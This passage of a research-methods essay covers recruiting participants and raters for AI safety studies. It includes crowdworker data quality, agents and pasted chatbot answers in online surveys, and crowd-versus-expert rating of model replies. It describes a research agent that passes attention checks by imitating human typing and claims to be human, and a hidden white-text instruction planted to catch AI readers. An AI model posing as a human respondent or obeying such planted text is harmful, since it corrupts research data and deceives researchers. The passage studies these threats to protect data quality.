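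Such errors make real relationships look weaker. If the errors in two measures are independent, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √((1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)), where e₁ and e₂ are the error shares. If generosity and risk-taking had a true correlation of 0.5 in both populations, researchers would observe about 0.35 among the students and 0.25 in the US sample. They might then mistake a difference in the quality of the answers for a real difference between the groups.

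In a randomized trial, random error in the outcome doesn't bias the raw difference between the groups, but it increases the standard deviation and so reduces the standardized effect size, d. With error shares of 37% and 15%, the noisier sample would need about 35% more people to detect the same effect equally well. Recruiting them is worthwhile if the alternative is a precise estimate for the wrong population. For example, the average gift among Caltech students had a standard error of less than one token but was 25 tokens below the average in the US sample.

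Each token was worth three times as much to the students as to the others. Snowberg and Yariv later ran the survey with 1,264 MTurk workers at half the original rate, and neither the answers nor the error changed much. This makes pay a less likely explanation for the students' results, although lower pay was not tested with the students themselves. The amount of noise also depends on where participants are recruited. In *The Experimenters’ Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) classed 60% of choices on MTurk as noise, compared with 19% on Prolific, in a game where the selfish choice was also the best one for the group.

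Researchers can measure the noise in an AI study in the same way, by asking a few questions twice in slightly different words. This is especially useful when comparing students with older people or with people who rarely use computers. Without it, a weaker effect in the second group could mean either that the chatbot helps them less or that the questionnaire confused them.

### Who volunteers, and who knows they are being watched

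Levitt and List worried that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative and eager for approval. The card dealers provided only weak evidence for this. Those who refused to come to the laboratory were less generous at the show than those who agreed, but the samples were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

Snowberg and Yariv could check this at Caltech because they had survey answers from nearly all the students and the laboratory's attendance records. The 350 students who had taken part in at least one experiment were much like the rest. When Snowberg and Yariv gave more weight to frequent participants, the average gift was 9 tokens out of 100, compared with 14 for the whole student body. Frequent participants were also slightly more willing to lie. If anything, volunteering was associated with less kindness, but the difference was much smaller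 than the gap between students and the public.

People may volunteer for AI studies for other reasons, such as enthusiasm for the technology or fear of it. Findings about generosity at Caltech don't show whether enthusiasts benefit more from a chatbot than other people do. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with some of the people who declined, or at least ask everyone they invite a question or two about AI before describing the study.

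To test the effect of being watched, Snowberg and Yariv had 97 students take the survey in the laboratory with the researchers in the room. Nearly all of them had taken it online a few months earlier, and their answers barely changed, apart from lower generosity and better reasoning scores, which also changed with practice. This differs from the card-show result, but the two experiments varied different things. The Caltech students knew both times that researchers would see their answers, whereas the dealers did not know that a study was under way. Moving a chatbot study from a laboratory to participants' homes may therefore change little if they still know that somebody will read their conversations.

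### Professionals in place of students

Economists have often recruited professionals instead of students for their experiments, and this has changed the results less than one might expect. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reviewed experiments with children, the elderly, professionals, rats and pigeons. Most effects went in the same direction across these groups, and almost all the differences were in size.

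Students and professionals both make a mistake known as the winner's curse. It arises when several people bid for an item worth the same to all of them, such as the right to drill for oil in one place, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated the most, so the winner tends to overpay unless bidders allow for this. Students often don't, and according to Kessler and Vesterlund, professionals in an experiment of this kind didn't either. They expect the size of the mistake to differ between students and oil executives. But they argue that in both groups, more people should make the mistake when there are more bidders, and public information about the item's value should reduce it.

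The trust game separated the two groups more clearly. One player passes money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. In an experiment that Levitt and List describe, chief executives in Costa Rica passed on more than students there did, and also returned more. The executives may be more trusting in daily life. They may also have cared more about how they looked to the researchers, or the sums may have been too small for them to care about keeping. Researchers can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and they would have the same doubt about a hospital director who behaved impeccably in a one-hour AI study.

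Kessler and Vesterlund cite Fréchette's count of 13 studies in which professionals and students played standard laboratory games. The professionals came closer than the students to the predictions of economic theory in only one, which suggests that working in business seldom makes people better at abstract games. The two groups didn't necessarily behave alike in the other 12, since the Costa Rican executives were further than the students from the selfish behaviour that simple theory predicts.

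Other researchers struggle to repeat experiments that used professionals, because professionals are expensive and hard to find. Fréchette notes that many studies have used sports-card traders, fruit pickers or soccer players because the researchers had connections or a personal interest. A group of doctors who all know the lead investigator is likewise a convenience sample, even if they are all fully qualified.

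Fréchette also reports that professionals sometimes act as they would at work even when the rules of the game make this inappropriate. This is a nuisance for an economist testing an abstract theory, but a study of whether radiologists notice an AI system's mistakes needs to capture those working habits, which students don't have. The economists' games also rarely contain an error that only a trained person could see. A student can learn the rules of an auction in ten minutes, but not how to recognise a small bleed on a head scan. The similarity between students and professionals in these games is therefore weak support for using students as overseers in tasks that depend on specialist knowledge.

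## Recruiting crowdworkers and checking that their answers are their own

Few AI safety teams can recruit radiologists, and many want a wider range of participants than a university can supply. These teams usually use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up for paid studies. The researchers never meet the participants, some of whom now get their answers from a language model.

### How panels work

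A direct panel, such as Prolific or CloudResearch, recruits its own members and keeps a record of each member across studies. A marketplace sends a survey to members of many outside panels, so the researcher may not know who checked their identities, or whether anyone did. Hybrid networks fall between the two. MTurk was a site for small online jobs of every kind, and researchers had to vet its workers themselves. Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to a notice from Amazon Mechanical Turk (2026), so results from MTurk now matter mainly for reading older studies.

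Direct panels can be selective. Gordon (2026), in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, reports that Prolific, his employer, admits 13% of the people on its waiting list and that 55% of those pass its entry checks, or about 7 in every 100 applicants. Researchers can then filter members by approval rating, the share of a person's past submissions that other researchers accepted. But a high rating may not reflect good work by the person now using the account. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, MTurk automatically approved any work that nobody had reviewed within 30 days, and people traded worker accounts on Facebook.

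Screening questions are also easy to get around. If a survey opens by asking whether the participant has ever confided in a chatbot during a crisis, some people will falsely say yes because they guess that only those who do can continue and be paid. Researchers can hide the question among others about everyday software. They can also ask about a chatbot that doesn't exist, since anyone who claims to have used it is probably saying yes to everything.

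MTurk let researchers pay as little as one cent per task, which Gordon blames for hurried work. Low prices do not always save money. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, calculated that one high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. Students cost nothing but took the longest to recruit, and they passed fewer attention checks than members of the two direct panels. The unusually consistent answers that Snowberg and Yariv got at Caltech may therefore not be typical of students. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, gives a much wider gap for 2026 in *The AI agent debate in online research*: $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. He has an obvious interest in the comparison.

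### How panel members differ from a system's users

Attentive panel members may still be poor stand-ins for real users. Prolific can balance a sample by age, sex and ethnicity, but its American members tend to be better educated than the public and to have more experience with AI. Its older members may be especially unusual for their age group because they look for paid tasks online. Such a sample may not reliably show how first-time users would respond to a support chatbot, though it might represent a chatbot's daily users better than a sample matched to the census would.

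Panel members also have more practice at taking part in studies. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) warned in *Online panels in social science research* that MTurk's population was small and potentially overused. Someone who has done several studies of AI advice may suspect that the researchers have planted a mistake, and look harder for it than someone using AI at work would.

### Careless people, pasted answers and autonomous agents

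Bad data from panels comes from three sources, which need different remedies. The oldest is people who don't read the questions or who lie to qualify. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of the responses they collected on MTurk came from humans, and they blamed bots. Jaffe, Litman and colleagues later examined the accounts behind such data, according to the Association for Psychological Science. When they showed these respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% gave the Indian-English name ("brinjal") instead of the American one. In video interviews, the researchers met real people, who often spoke little English and were taking part for the money.

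Careless answers especially distort surveys about rare harms. Suppose 0.5% of chatbot users have received advice that endangered them, and 2% of respondents say yes to everything. The survey would find a rate of about 2.5%, five times the true rate.

Other participants read the questions but paste them into a chatbot and submit what it writes. Some only want help with grammar or translation, but the researcher sees only the finished text and can't tell them apart from people who let the chatbot form the opinion.

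Finally, an autonomous agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, can take the whole survey. Westwood (2025) built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. One part reads each page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other is a language model that plays a persona with an assigned age, income and education and keeps track of its earlier answers. Westwood ran the agent 300 times through 20 attention checks, questions that test only whether the respondent is reading. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some researchers try to expose AI with tasks that are easy for a model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, but the agent declined 97.7% of these.

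In a replication of a study on support for military strikes, the agent also worked out the experiment's purpose in 85% of runs in one condition and 96% in the other. Westwood warns that such agents can produce data that confirm whatever the researcher seems to expect.

### The dispute over whether agents are already in the data

Westwood tested the agent on his own survey, not on a live panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel, passing its identity checks, building up a credible history and taking study after study without detection. They conclude that Westwood demonstrated a capability but gave little evidence of how often anyone uses it. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*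 (PNAS), which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026, and they posted it unchanged.

The reply also covers a second exchange in the same journal. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) extended the warning to experiments that measure behaviour such as response times, and suggested that bots might already have entered one of the group's own Prolific datasets. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (Chetverikov, 2026) compared those data with data from a similar offline task and argued that unusual response times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group accepted that their markers for bots were insufficient, but showed videos of bots performing three standard tasks.

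Westwood and Frederick replied in PNAS to Van der Stigchel's group, saying they had evidence of substantial contamination. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood and Frederick didn't publish their questionnaire or sampling method, and that they took none of the usual steps to discourage AI use before measuring it.

Rothschild and colleagues are right to distinguish what agents can do from how common they are. But a failure to find agents is only as convincing as the detector. Westwood has withheld the agent's code, and Prolific has not given outside researchers access to its detector, so nobody independent can test the agent against the detector, which would be the most informative check.

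### How common each problem is

The largest comparison of platforms is Gordon and colleagues' *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. An automated check for AI agents flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, like those of older scripted bots, whereas language models that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The quality of human answers varied widely. It was highest on direct panels, lower on hybrid networks and lowest on marketplaces, and these differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or of AI-assisted answers.

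Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of the authors are Prolific employees and a third is a past adviser, while the academic authors said the company hadn't paid them. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 2.4% of surveys completed by agents like the five in the trial, and it could miss more from an agent built to evade detection. It could also wrongly flag up to 2.4% of surveys completed by people, so the 1% flagged on other platforms may include no agents.

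CloudResearch, which also sells access to participants, gives an even lower figure. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the company has started to detect autonomous agents, but in less than 0.1% of its traffic.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people whom they tested in person. If every agent fails and f is the share of humans who fail, the share of agents is

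a = (observed failure rate − f) / (1 − f).

For Prolific, where 6% failed, this gives an estimate of 3.7% when f is 2.4%. But people at home may pay less attention than people in a laboratory. If 5% of those at home fail, the estimate falls to about 1%, close to what Gordon and colleagues found.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for pasted answers in surveys of 250 people in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied a survey question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. They ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk, requiring an approval rating above 98% on both, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. They could not confirm who had used a model. Some of the MTurk answers may have come from scripts or random clicking, and 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related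 internet addresses, which suggests that they may have been working together.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025). In the main study they blocked pasting and added other checks, and only 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

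| Study | What the researchers counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Signs of an autonomous agent | 11–16% | At most 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing a test for AI | 40% | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |
| Xu and Malkin | Repeated pasting, or admitting AI use | 84% | 8% on Prolific |
| Rilla and colleagues (pilot) | Any copying or pasting on one page | Not studied | 45% on Prolific |

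The figures in the last column differ mostly because the teams counted different things. Xu and Malkin recorded at least one copy or paste from 31% of their participants when pasting was possible, so they would also have reported a much higher figure if they had used a count as loose as the Max Planck pilot's. The task also matters, because people have more reason to use a chatbot for writing than for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a model to summarise text. An AI safety team that asks for long written explanations on Prolific should therefore expect more pasted answers than Xu and Malkin found with their five-minute survey.

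### Checks, in the order to use them

1. Recruit in two stages. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend running a baseline study first and inviting back only the people who gave good answers. This removes many careless participants, but not those who are careful only once. It also leaves a sample that may be more conscientious than the system's users.

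2. Ask participants to answer without AI, and explain why. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in the Prolific group that got this request, against 8% without it, although with 50 people in each group the difference could be chance. The request also stops some agents. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's browser agent refused the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30. Determined cheats will ignore the request, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, notes that a warning may give people the idea.

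3. Include a comprehension question and a few short open questions. Only 67% of Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users passed the comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, probably because they clicked through the multiple-choice items without reading. Good agents pass such questions. Open questions can reveal a model's wordiness. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected AI users wrote more than one word, compared with 6% of the rest.

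4. Record copying and pasting, with participants' consent, but don't block it. The record catches the easiest way of using a chatbot and misses answers that somebody retypes, as well as agents that simulate typing. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

5. Add an automated bot test and a hidden instruction. Rilla and colleagues put white text on a white page that told any software reading it to mention hazelnuts. Sixteen participants did, and only two of them had a suspicious score on the bot test, so neither check can replace the other. A sophisticated agent may recognise the trap. A blind person's screen reader, on the other hand, may read the hidden text aloud.

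6. At the end, ask whether the participant used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect payment. This catches honest people and some random clickers. On Prolific, everyone denied it, including those whom Xu and Malkin had flagged. The two commercial agents that completed surveys admitted it in 61 of 63 cases, but Westwood's agent, which had instructions to pass as human, always claimed to be one.

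7. Read the open answers side by side. Rilla and colleagues found identical nonsensical answers from people who had passed their other checks. Reading won't catch an agent that varies its wording to suit a persona.

This procedure should not use AI-text detectors as grounds for exclusion. Xu and Malkin cite repeated findings that these detectors are unreliable even on long texts, and survey answers are usually short.

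### The cost of excluding real people

When agents are rare, even an accurate check can exclude more real people than agents. If 20 of 1,000 respondents are agents, a check that catches 90% of agents but also flags 2.4% of humans will flag 18 agents and about 24 humans. If researchers use five such checks and exclude anyone who fails one, they will lose about 11% of the humans, assuming the errors are independent. It is better to treat one weak signal as a reason to look more closely, and to exclude people only when several signals agree.

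The people excluded for pasting are unlikely to be a random sample. People who translate the questions or write their answers in another program will paste more often than confident native speakers. If they also respond differently to a support chatbot, excluding them changes the result.

Excluding participants can also undo randomization. Suppose one group talks to a chatbot while the other reads a dull leaflet, and bored leaflet readers paste in more of their answers. Removing everyone who pastes would leave the leaflet group with only its most patient members. Researchers can avoid this by excluding people only on checks made before random assignment. For later checks, they should at least set the rules in advance. Whether to pay excluded workers is a separate decision. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected, which protects honest workers from losing both the fee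 and a good approval rating over a false alarm.

### Why model-written answers do most damage in safety studies

Random answers mostly add noise, but answers from a model pull the results towards the model. This matters most when a study compares people with an AI system. Suppose that unaided people catch 50% of the errors in a set of reports and the AI catches 80%. If 30% of the human participants secretly use the AI, and do as well as it does, the apparent human rate becomes 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. In general,

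observed gap = (1 − c) × true gap,

where c is the share of participants who pass off the system's answers as their own. A larger sample doesn't correct this. A human uplift study has the same problem if people in the group without AI use it anyway, since the study will then understate how much AI helps.

Model-written answers also hide differences between people. In Xu and Malkin's survey about privacy, suspected AI answers were more alike than the other answers, and requests to have data deleted appeared in them about a third as often. If researchers check silicon subjects against such answers, the simulation will look more accurate than it is. Similarly, when raters consult a chatbot, researchers can mistake its preferences for agreement among people.

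Sometimes, though, AI help belongs in the study. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) raises the question of when such help is now a normal part of how people respond. If a company's overseers will have a chatbot open while they check another system's work, a study that bans chatbots measures a different kind of oversight. The researchers should give every participant the same tool and record how they use it. If they also want to know what people can do alone, they should add a group without the tool.

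## Using crowdworkers to rate what models say

Even a rater who reads carefully and doesn't use a chatbot can misjudge a reply, or judge it in a way other people would reject. The consequences depend on whether developers use the rating to measure a finished system or to train a new one.

### Ratings as measurement and as training signal

When a study uses ratings to measure a chatbot's behavior, raters' mistakes directly affect the reported figure. If 20% of a chatbot's replies contain dangerous advice and raters notice half of them, the reported rate is 10%. A comparison with another chatbot could also be wrong if that chatbot worded its bad advice more convincingly and raters missed more of it.

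RLHF trains a chatbot using predictions of which responses raters will choose. Raters' random mistakes make those predictions less accurate, but consistent mistakes can do more harm because the training pushes the chatbot towards whatever raters reward.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters reward. One group of Prolific members scored replies from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while another marked specific errors in the same replies. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a further experiment, quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a reply sounded. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. This is only weak evidence that RLHF was the cause, since the models differed in other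 ways.

### Questions with a right answer

Some questions about a reply have an answer that an expert can look up or work out, such as whether it gives the correct dose of a drug. On these questions, a crowd can simply be wrong. Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects this by giving models hidden instructions to write cautiously or confidently. They compared the crowd's error marks with their own careful marks on a subset of the replies:

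| Tone of the replies | Replies in which the crowd marked a factual error | Replies in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers, rating the confident replies as the most accurate. The researchers marked only about 60 replies per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large for that. Inattention probably doesn't explain the gap, because raters recruited in a similar way for the earlier experiment spotted replies to the wrong question more than 97% of the time and agreed fairly well about factual errors. The instructions also told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Attention checks and agreement between raters therefore can't show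 that a crowd's ratings are correct.

Later work found a similar weakness in models that act as raters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers sound more confident and recorded how often model judges changed their verdicts. The probability of a given verdict shifted by at most 2 percentage points under one judging prompt, but by 8 to 14 under another. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review scientific papers that differed only in writing style. Five of the models significantly preferred fluent, confident versions to hesitant, non-native ones, by as much as nine to one.

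Translation is the clearest case of experts overturning a crowd's ranking. In the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, 115 crowdworkers scored translations from Chinese into English. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared nine entries on these scores, and a translation by a human professional came last. Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators mark every error in the same texts. An entry usually lost 5 points for a major error, such as a mistranslated phrase, and 1 point for a minor one. By this measure, the human translation came second, behind another human translation. Across all the entries, the new scores correlated negatively with the crowd's.

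The WMT crowd had compared each translation with an English reference version, not with the Chinese original, so the method might have been at fault rather than the raters. Freitag and colleagues could check this because they also had crowdworkers and professionals rate translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, with the original text alongside. The professionals again ranked both human translations at the top, while the crowd ranked one of them seventh out of ten. Some of the difference arose because the professionals' scores were averages of three ratings, while the crowd's were single ratings. But the professionals ranked the translations almost the same way on this scale as they had when marking errors, which suggests that expertise mattered more than the method.

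### Crowd and expert labels on safety content

Comparisons of crowds and experts on safety content usually report an agreement statistic, because the raw percentage of matching labels can mislead. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on harmful counselling replies with those of two experts. They matched in 78% to 87% of cases, which sounds high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. It is

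κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Suppose each rater calls 87% of replies harmful. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 77% of replies, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.34.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) applied a method like Freitag and colleagues' error marking to emotional support. The researchers took 30 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and had a model answer each post in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Raters recorded whether each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the person's account of it. Endorsement can be harmless, but it can also confirm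 a mistaken belief that everyone is hostile. The raters were 94 Prolific members, two annotators from a university counselling programme, and two models, Qwen and Claude.

| Kappa between | Soothing | Offering another view | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained annotators | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Crowd average and annotators' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen and annotators' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
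| Claude and annotators' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen and Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A majority of the crowd raters identified 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators agreed on. With so few instances, the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The crowd missed the other 12 even though its scoring guide, adapted for laypeople from the annotators' guide, asked about endorsement. The crowd also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more in a larger set of replies. Training a chatbot on such helpfulness ratings would therefore do little to reduce endorsement.

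The crowd looks better in the table, where its average on endorsement matches the annotators' average about as well as individual annotators match each other. That comparison favors the crowd because averaging removes some of each person's random error. For the same reason, the models' higher figures don't show that they judge endorsement better than a trained person does.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine, with only ten laypeople and five physicians. The laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

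Experts can also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards, then rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists differed most on replies about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least on those about ADHD.

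Much of this disagreement was about where to set the standard. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because few reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI. Another accepted a suggestion to seek professional help as enough, and gave an average of 3.8. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic, was −0.20 for this scale, meaning that the psychiatrists differed more over the same reply than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues infer that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but giving nearly every reply a 2 is not the same as ranking the replies in reverse. If the same three people rated two chatbots, such differences in strictness would mostly cancel out in the comparison, but they would still affect a claim that a certain percentage of replies is acceptable.

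### Questions on which publics differ

Raters can't look up whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI, or whether a joke about religion is offensive. Different groups of people may reasonably disagree about the joke, and averaging their ratings conceals this. Suppose 30% of group A and 70% of group B call a reply unsafe. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, the average is 50%, the same as for a reply that splits each group evenly. If 80% of the raters come from group A, the figure falls to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38%. If five raters from that pool then decide by majority vote, they will label the reply safe about 72% of the time, and the dataset won't show that most of group B objects to it.

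In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five, to make differences between raters visible. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States, balanced by ethnicity and age, each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. In these conversations, users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings for every conversation. They found that some demographic traits influenced safety ratings more than others.

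In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. These experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so the labels alone don't show whether the crowd missed dangers that the experts recognised or the experts applied a stricter policy that the public doesn't share.

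Recent studies have extended this work to AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected harm ratings by gender, age and ethnicity, and asked raters separately about harm to themselves and to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher harm scores than men on both questions. But demographic groups are only a rough guide to such differences. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites findings that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, though they cost more to measure. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed DICES to work out the rules each group seemed to follow. Some rules that looked unique to one group were different descriptions of conversations that other groups labelled the same way.

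Preferences between chatbots also vary with who is asked. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 Prolific members born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the replies. One model ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, so some of these differences may reflect what people in each region talked about.

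Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice tended to suit the US sample better on average than the choice of a representative group, but it suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model was a participant's top choice less than half the time when it appeared beside three others.

Recruiting more varied raters doesn't help if the replies they choose between are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 models. The models' English replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the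 time on average. Asking the model for four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Without that instruction, a rater who wants a religious answer to a question about grief will often have to choose among secular ones.

### Models as raters

Many developers now use models to score replies, and some crowdworkers do the same without telling them, by pasting the questions into a chatbot. The broadest recent comparison of models and crowdworkers uses political texts, not safety content. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, 165 crowdworkers and three PhD students (themselves) label texts from 14 published studies using the same written rules. All the models except the oldest agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with the students less. The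 students had no joint training on the tasks, so a trained team might set a higher standard.

The same texts were also difficult for both models and people. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, a model matched a student on 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, but on only 66% when they differed. Rewriting one vague set of rules raised the students' agreement from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. A similar rewrite could probably help Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agree more, for example by requiring every reply to mention that it comes from an AI. But it would settle their disagreement by adopting one psychiatrist's standard, which is a policy decision and reveals nothing new about the replies.

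When people disagree, no rater can match all of them. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), two human judgements of the same pair of statements favoured the same statement 75.2% of the time, so even the best possible scorer could match at most 87.1% of them. A model that matches 80% of human labels may therefore be close to the limit, and researchers should calculate that limit before calling the other 20% errors.

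Agreement between two models is limited evidence that their ratings are correct. In Chi and colleagues' study, Qwen and Claude agreed with each other on endorsement more than either did with the trained annotators, perhaps because they share some mistakes. Models are also better suited to describing a reply than to deciding whether people should like it. Zhang and colleagues used a model to identify which of two replies better expressed a given value, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time. They still had to ask people in Brazil and India to find out how many wanted replies that expressed that value.

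### Choosing the raters

Researchers must first decide who counts as a qualified rater. For a question of fact, a qualified rater can tell right answers from wrong ones, and researchers can test this with a few replies whose errors they already know. Some of those errors should be in confident, well-written replies, because those are the errors that crowds miss. Errors that a system has deliberately hidden are even harder to catch. For a question of preference, the qualified raters are members of the target population.

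The next choice is how many people should rate each reply. If a single rating has an ICC of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Crowd ratings of endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.08, so the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of only 0.21. Reaching 0.75 would take about 35 crowdworkers, or about nine of the psychiatrists, whose overall ICC was 0.27. Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

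When ranking systems, rating more replies is often better than collecting more ratings of each one. Freitag and colleagues estimated that with one professional rating per sentence, a reliable ranking needed about 950 ratings per system for English-to-German translation and 3,700 for Chinese-to-English. They also recommend using the same sentences, and if possible the same raters, for every system. Studies of disagreement need many more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item for DICES rose from 40 to 100 after allowing for each rater's habits across conversations. A strict rater is strict every time, so 350 ratings from one person contain less information than 350 ratings from different people.

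Researchers then have to decide whether to keep a record of the disagreement. Storing each rating with an anonymous rater number and a few of the rater's relevant traits takes little effort, and nobody can recover this information from a majority vote. A report that would normally give a single rate can give a range instead, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. For example, if 80 of 1,000 replies are clearly unsafe and another 60 are debatable, the rate is between 8% and 14%. A developer who needs one label per reply should state the rule used to choose it. If a reply counts as unsafe whenever most of any group says so, the reply that 70% of group B rated unsafe would get that label.

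Experts are worth paying for when the question has a right answer, a mistake could hurt somebody, and a test shows that cheaper raters miss such mistakes. Expert review can be manageable. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led review of 888 chatbot replies, which found that 5% to 13% were unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

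A developer might try to save money by sending experts only the replies that a crowd has flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the crowd catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 14% of the safe ones, as Chi and colleagues' raters did with endorsement. The experts would receive 163 replies, find 30 unsafe ones and miss the other 20. If they also checked a random 200 of the unflagged replies, they would find about five more unsafe ones, enough to show that the crowd was missing a substantial share. At least two experts should rate some of the same replies, because with only one, the developer can't tell how much the result depends on that person's standards.

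## Using non-experts in place of expert overseers

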